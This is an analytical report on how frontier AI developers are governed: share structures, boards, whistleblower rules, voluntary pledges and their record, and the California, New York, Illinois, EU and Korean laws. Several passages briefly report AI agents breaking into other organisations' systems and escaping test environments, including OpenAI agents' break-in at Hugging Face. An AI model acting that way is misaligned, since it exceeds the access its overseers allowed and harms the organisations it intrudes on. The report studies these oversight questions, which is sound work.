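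Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. But Anthropic's version has unusual terms. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders' share of the vote lapses once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, which would leave the trust with the most power in the company.

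Until then, the trust is better protected against investors than against the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that let them vote only on limited matters.

An outside investor who thinks the trust is failing has little recourse. Sharma found that investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The listing valued Anthropic at well over $1 trillion, so such a stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' group have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

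Listing did make Anthropic more open in one clear way. When loops described the company's structure on 7 October, the trust agreement was secret. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed it with the securities regulator, and anyone can now read its terms.

The founders still face some financial pressure. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake but may still want its value to grow.

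### OpenAI's board before and after 2023

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and its commercial business. Investors had no vote on the board's membership. On 17 November the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Most employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

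An independent review found that the board dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, rather than over concern about AI safety, so the crisis did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. It did show the limits of formal power, because the board could legally dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff stay, and without them there would have been little left to govern. A board that ordered a halt would depend on the same people to carry it out. The 2023 board explained very little about its decision, but staff might support a halt if the board clearly explained a safety reason for it.

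In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have opposed the change because they supervise charities in their states. Both set conditions for not objecting.

California set out its conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes in safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is the clearest power to stop a model that anyone outside management holds at a leading developer. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, added that on safety and security questions the company's directors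 may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That duty is stricter than the balancing usually expected of directors in a public benefit corporation.

The committee may still find it hard to use its authority. Many foundation directors also sit on the board of the business they supervise, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote. Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. She also says outsiders can hardly know how well the company is governed, because the law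 requires it to publish so little.

### Employees who object

Staff usually learn of a problem before directors do. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them with workers on a Toyota production line, any of whom can pull a cord to stop production without fear of punishment. No leading AI company gives its researchers a similar power to stop a model. They can warn a manager, report to a regulator, speak publicly or resign.

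California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against some employees who report concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's own rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

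SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report suspected lawbreaking. The SB 53 protections apply only if the employee reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

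Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after press reports. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but judged that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

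In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the three had disclosed.

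Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

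Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation. A company has to protect secrets, including details that would help attackers. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired will probably say less. The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report, so it would not protect an employee who spoke only to METR.

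### How much these structures matter

The best evidence that legal form matters comes from Anthropic. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Investors who disliked the decision could sell their shares but could not vote the founders out, and the directors were legally required to consider more than profit. The chief executive of a conventional company without a controlling shareholder would have taken a larger personal risk by pausing. OpenAI's agreements with two states also give public officials grounds to intervene if the company weakens the committee that can halt a release.

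No trust or safety committee, however, is known to have prevailed over a chief executive who wanted to release a model, and the one board that removed a chief executive lost control within days. People close to management often choose the overseers. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". These structures currently seem much better at protecting executives from investors when the executives want to stop than at stopping executives who want to continue.

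A right to stop a model is also less useful if the company cannot afford to use it. Sharma recommends that finance chiefs calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, and that anyone who overrides a pause record the reasons before the release. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic could probably pay for a three-month delay, but a halt of several years would be much harder to sustain because it would still have to pay for the computing power.

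## Voluntary pledges to governments and how well they have been kept

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that a company makes to a government, usually alongside its competitors. No court enforces it, as with a company's own safety policy. The leading AI developers have made four main pledges of this kind since 2023.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect their weights and report on them publicly | None |
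| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks exceed its limits | February 2025 for the framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, with checks by staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

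### What each side gains

A government can secure a pledge faster than it can pass a law, because a pledge doesn't need a legislature. The 2026 accord went from a conversation at a state dinner to a signed text in about a week. A pledge can also cover companies in several countries. The Seoul signers included companies from the United States, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and no single parliament could have bound them all.

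Voluntary pledges let companies try different ways of keeping a promise and use the same approach in countries with different laws, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Companies also often influence the wording, and they may avoid a stricter law if a pledge reduces the pressure on legislators to act. The danger for the public is decoupling, where a company signs a pledge and carries on as before.

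A company that breaks a pledge risks bad publicity and the government's displeasure. In the United States it might also, in principle, face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. That looks unlikely given the commission's recent record. In December 2025 its two remaining members voted to set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, partly because the order conflicted with the president's AI policy, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The Rytr case concerned possible misuse of a product rather than a broken promise, so it doesn't settle how the FTC would treat a pledge. But the FTC's chairman also helps lead the president's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so he would have to accuse a company of deceiving the public about an agreement that his own task force oversees.

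### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments on product safety, system security and public trust.

The pledges originally covered less than the headlines suggested. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it applied to no released product on the day of signing. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the pledges stayed in place.

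Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed less than six months before evidence collection ended.

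| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
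| Secure model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir has no points in the first and full marks in the second. The lower figure fits the researchers' statement that no company got full marks.

This study gives no credit for undisclosed compliance, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get the same score as one that left them exposed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. The 17% therefore measures how much compliance the public could confirm, and actual security may have been better. Still, for each point on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn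 it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Other scoring choices were generous to the companies. Fourteen of them got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produced either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

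Some of the lowest scores were for promises that would have strengthened outsiders or safety staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them.

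The study cannot show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Existing differences could also explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, since the members were the richest developers and had the largest safety teams.

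The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their answers, and a main cause of the disagreements was vague wording, such as "protecting children" and "advancing privacy". Such wording usually lets a company argue that it has kept its word. Meta, for example, said publicly that it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for that because they read the commitment as requiring more than public disclosure.

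They recommend that future pledges define what counts as success, suit each company's role in the industry, and require it to report publicly on what it has done. Anthropic already lists its commitments, and the actions it has taken on each, on a web page. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove compliance.

### Seoul and the retreat from pausing

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more precise in one respect, because each signer promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

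Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 eventual signers had not. According to the Future of Life Institute, two of the original sixteen, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had not by June 2026. Even so, the Seoul pledge probably prompted more new action than the White House commitments did, because few companies had a framework before it.

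Companies have been less faithful to the promise to stop. The institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous limits. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, Google DeepMind through its parent company. They could make these changes without renouncing the commitments because each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite the framework that contains them. Some of the new conditions for pausing depend on what competitors do.

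The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts reviewed public evidence up to 3 June and five companies' answers to a questionnaire. They graded companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind next. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to keep control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

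The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each banned military uses of their models, and that all four gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. This was a change to company policy rather than a broken pledge to a government, and governments were among the customers who wanted it.

Expert grades are less reproducible than Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no scores. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see whether reviewers who produced a C+ agreed or gave very different grades. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

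The institute campaigns on AI as well as grading AI companies, and its choice of indicators reflects this. They include whether a company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could have excellent safeguards and still disagree with that statement. However, these two indicators are unlikely to have decided the ranking, and the reviewers include respected academics such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a company's policy.

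### The White House accord

The next pledge was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

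The signers for the companies were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments, which the text calls layers of control and audit. Each company must:

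1. monitor what its models can do and how well they behave, during training and in use, and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to get problems fixed;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of them and see that the company deals with what they find.

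Zuckerberg was the main author of the accord. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies met Trump, and Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

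The accord gave Trump a response to the incidents that did not require the regulation he opposes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as formally making self-regulation Washington's answer to AI safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who wants development to slow down, called it only "a start". The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, so both Sacks and Amodei can claim that it supports their position.

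Critics focused on enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. The reporters also noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee, and Anthropic had promised outside reviews. But the Future of Life Institute had found no advisory, audit or oversight body of any kind at xAI, and no audit mechanism for the safety frameworks at Meta or Google DeepMind. If those three companies keep the accord, they will have to create new audit or oversight arrangements.

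At first the accord had no timetable. In October Trump put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of AI policy, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

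The last item is less firm. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make it possible for the first time to tell whether a signer is late. But there is no penalty for lateness and no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports in 2028. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company writes its own standards, so a clean audit could reflect a weak standard. How much access the auditors will have is a separate problem.

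The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring outside review, but otherwise it repeats their faults. It does not define "robust" controls, and it sets the same requirements for a chipmaker as for companies whose main AI product is a chatbot. All the reports go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish them. A company that kept every promise in private would therefore score zero under Wang and colleagues' method.

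People harmed by a model can still sue without relying on the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, mentions a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit relies on a California law against computer crime.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, six countries including France and Canada and ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

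Shared alerts could be useful, since a flaw in one company's test environment may well exist in another's. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and an alert system is less useful without two of the largest developers. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, which Microsoft had not, so each company could choose which promises to make.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

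Two older industries tried self-regulation after disasters, and their records help to explain what AI pledges lack. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice on issues such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to adopt it, but for its first decade or so the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties.

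King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme worked. US law required large plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, so the researchers could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others in their sector. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could use membership to hide their poor performance, because nobody would expose or expel them.

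A voluntary programme can still do some good. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion does serious harm to the plant's owner, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, pledges should work best for failures that would hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of its model's weights, and worst for those that would hurt strangers.

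The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. The institute sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, and it rates the plant on what they find. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) describes how the institute presented the ratings at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, so that the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion mattered most. The title refers to the utilities' shared belief that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

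Rees uses the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show the limits of peer pressure. The institute criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the utility's directors, and the top executives left. The industry's inspectors knew what was wrong, but they got the changes they wanted only after the regulator had shown that it would close the plant.

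Rees's evidence is less rigorous than King and Lenox's. He relied on documents and interviews, and he could not compare members with non-members because every utility had joined. Tighter government regulation after Three Mile Island must also account for some of the improvement in safety. But he identifies what the chemical programme lacked: inspectors with access to every plant, ratings that executives cared about, and a regulator able to stop operations.

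The nuclear institute kept its plant reports confidential, while the chemical industry advertised its programme widely, so publicity doesn't explain the difference between the two. This qualifies Wang and colleagues' case for public reporting. Such reporting helps outsiders judge a pledge, but it may do less to change behaviour than a knowledgeable inspector backed by a regulator.

The White House accord includes only part of the nuclear arrangement. Each developer will hire its own auditor, so no single body will audit and compare them all. The signers have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings could grow into such a body, but Amazon and Microsoft are not part of the accord. The accord also gives no regulator the power to stop a company that ignores its auditor.

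AI developers would also find peer inspection harder to accept than nuclear utilities did. In the 1980s most nuclear utilities had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another utility was no commercial threat. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems would learn things that OpenAI could use to compete with Anthropic.

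## How company safety policies became law

The first laws on frontier AI took their main requirement from the companies' own practice. In the opening of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the legal database AGORA). SB 53 therefore requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have since copied that requirement, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a version of it.

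Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary policies such as its own helped inform all these rules except the Illinois law, which came later. The company has an interest in saying so, but the wording of the California and New York laws supports the claim.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely, including copies and modified versions. It would also have imposed duties on auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities. Experts said that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International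 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Many AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a better approach, and their report of June 2025 recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of the report into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*, calls the bill narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch".

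SB 53 doesn't resolve Newsom's objection, because it also applies to the largest models and its main duties fall only on companies with high revenue. An early version required the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers became a serious danger, but lawmakers dropped that clause. Instead, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. In July 2025, lawmakers also added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring less of companies, which probably explains its success better than Newsom's stated objection does.

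New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk. Lawmakers later removed that ban, and CSIS found that the bill also lost mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections during its passage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It repeals the earlier text and replaces it with one that often follows California's word for word. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once one state had passed a law the industry could accept, others moved quickly towards it.

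### What the laws require

The table compares the five main laws. An operation is a single calculation during training, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| Law | Status and start | Who has the main duties | Risks | Outside audit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI rules | In force; duties since August 2025 | Makers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates; no revenue test | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, harm to fundamental rights | Not in the act; the Code of Practice requires outside evaluation, with exceptions | AI Office |
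| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Weapons, cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, loss of control | No | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | No | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
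| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; company registration from January 2027, framework from January 2028 | As in California | As in California | Yes, every year from January 2028 | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Operators of systems above 10²⁶ operations, a figure set by decree | Safety risks across the system's life cycle | No | Ministry of Science and ICT |

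Under SB 53, a framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies after assessing a model, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal deployment. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

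When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

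All three state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A series of smaller accidents would not count, however much harm they did in total.

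The revenue test leaves another gap. In California, a company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year need only report serious incidents, avoid false statements about risk and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue could therefore build one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework.

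The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's law uses only the word "describes". A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law and can make rules, which could matter a great deal if they define how much detail is enough. A large developer must also file a statement of its ownership before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This is a form of registration, since the office doesn't have to approve the model.

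Illinois went further and became the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model, although CSIS groups the audit duty with outside evaluations of models.

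The EU rules have two levels. According to CSIS, every model trained with more than 10²³ operations needs technical documentation and a copyright policy. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office can add a smaller model to this group if it considers the model dangerous enough, a power that no US state regulator has.

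These four EU duties are very general, so the details are in the Code of Practice. A company can sign the code to show that it complies, or try to show this another way. Signers agree to write a safety framework and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they define "acceptable" themselves. They must also use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. Companies argued that this requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical measures to reduce risk, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

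South Korea's law mostly promotes AI and regulates its uses, but a short section covers the largest systems. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. This duty resembles the EU's more than California's, because it requires risk management directly instead of depending on a company's published promises.

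### Where nine frameworks agree

In an analysis that runs to June 2026, CSIS compared nine texts: SB 1047, the three state laws passed so far, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic proposed in 2025. All nine require companies to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks and reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also require companies to protect their models from theft. That omission surprised CSIS because a model's weights are such a valuable asset.

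The nine differ more in scope than in method. SB 1047 was the only one with a power to shut models down and the only one to put duties on the owners of computing clusters. The EU's rules cover the most models and the most kinds of harm. Michigan's bill would cover cheaper models, with computing costs as low as $5 million, if the developer had spent $100 million on computing over the past year.

The difference in computing thresholds could greatly affect how many models the rules cover. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that California's main duties would apply only to xAI and OpenAI, while the EU's stricter rules would cover all of these models.

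The Californian figure is probably too low. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so Epoch has to estimate it, and Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53 even though it had no model in the top group. The law also counts the computing power a developer uses to refine a model after its original training, which is especially hard for outsiders to estimate. The public therefore can't reliably tell which companies the law covers, and state officials would need the companies' own records to be certain.

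CSIS attributes the similarities to the people involved. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then worked on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped write both the code and the California report that led to SB 53. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. Because the nine frameworks share authors, advisers and lobbyists, their agreement is weaker evidence that the shared measures are good than agreement among independent groups would be. The strictest ideas also disappeared when the industry objected, and CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone could accept.

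Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the study, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, and the study favours binding rules. But readers can easily check its account of how the American bills lost their stricter clauses, because the earlier versions are public.

### A standard that each company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a company to describe its safeguards and how it defines its risk thresholds, but sets no limit on risk itself. The company can set the thresholds at any level, and its safeguards don't have to be strong enough to stop a given kind of attack. Leaving one of the ten required subjects out of the framework would break the law, but covering all ten in vague terms probably wouldn't. The attorney general can take a company to court for departing from its framework, but has no clear way to challenge a framework for being too weak.

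This gives companies a reason to be imprecise, because a company that commits to a number takes on more legal risk than one that avoids numbers. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own numerical limit on lying, California would have had a definite commitment to enforce. By contrast, a promise that the company "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to break.

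Companies could sign the Seoul commitments and then fail to publish a framework, but SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish one. It also prohibits them from keeping material changes secret or lying about whether they follow their policies. These duties make it easier for outsiders to see what a company has promised, but have much less influence on how much it promises.

### Anthropic's two documents

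Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its competitors already followed. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it instead of submitting its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept voluntary.

According to Anthropic, the new framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The voluntary policy names some safeguards, such as filters against biological weapons.

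Much of Anthropic's voluntary policy is not a promise, so Gallagher's contrast between detailed voluntary promises and a vague legal document needs some qualification. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and its recommendations for the whole industry don't bind it. But the safeguards it does promise are in the voluntary policy, which it treats as not covered by the law.

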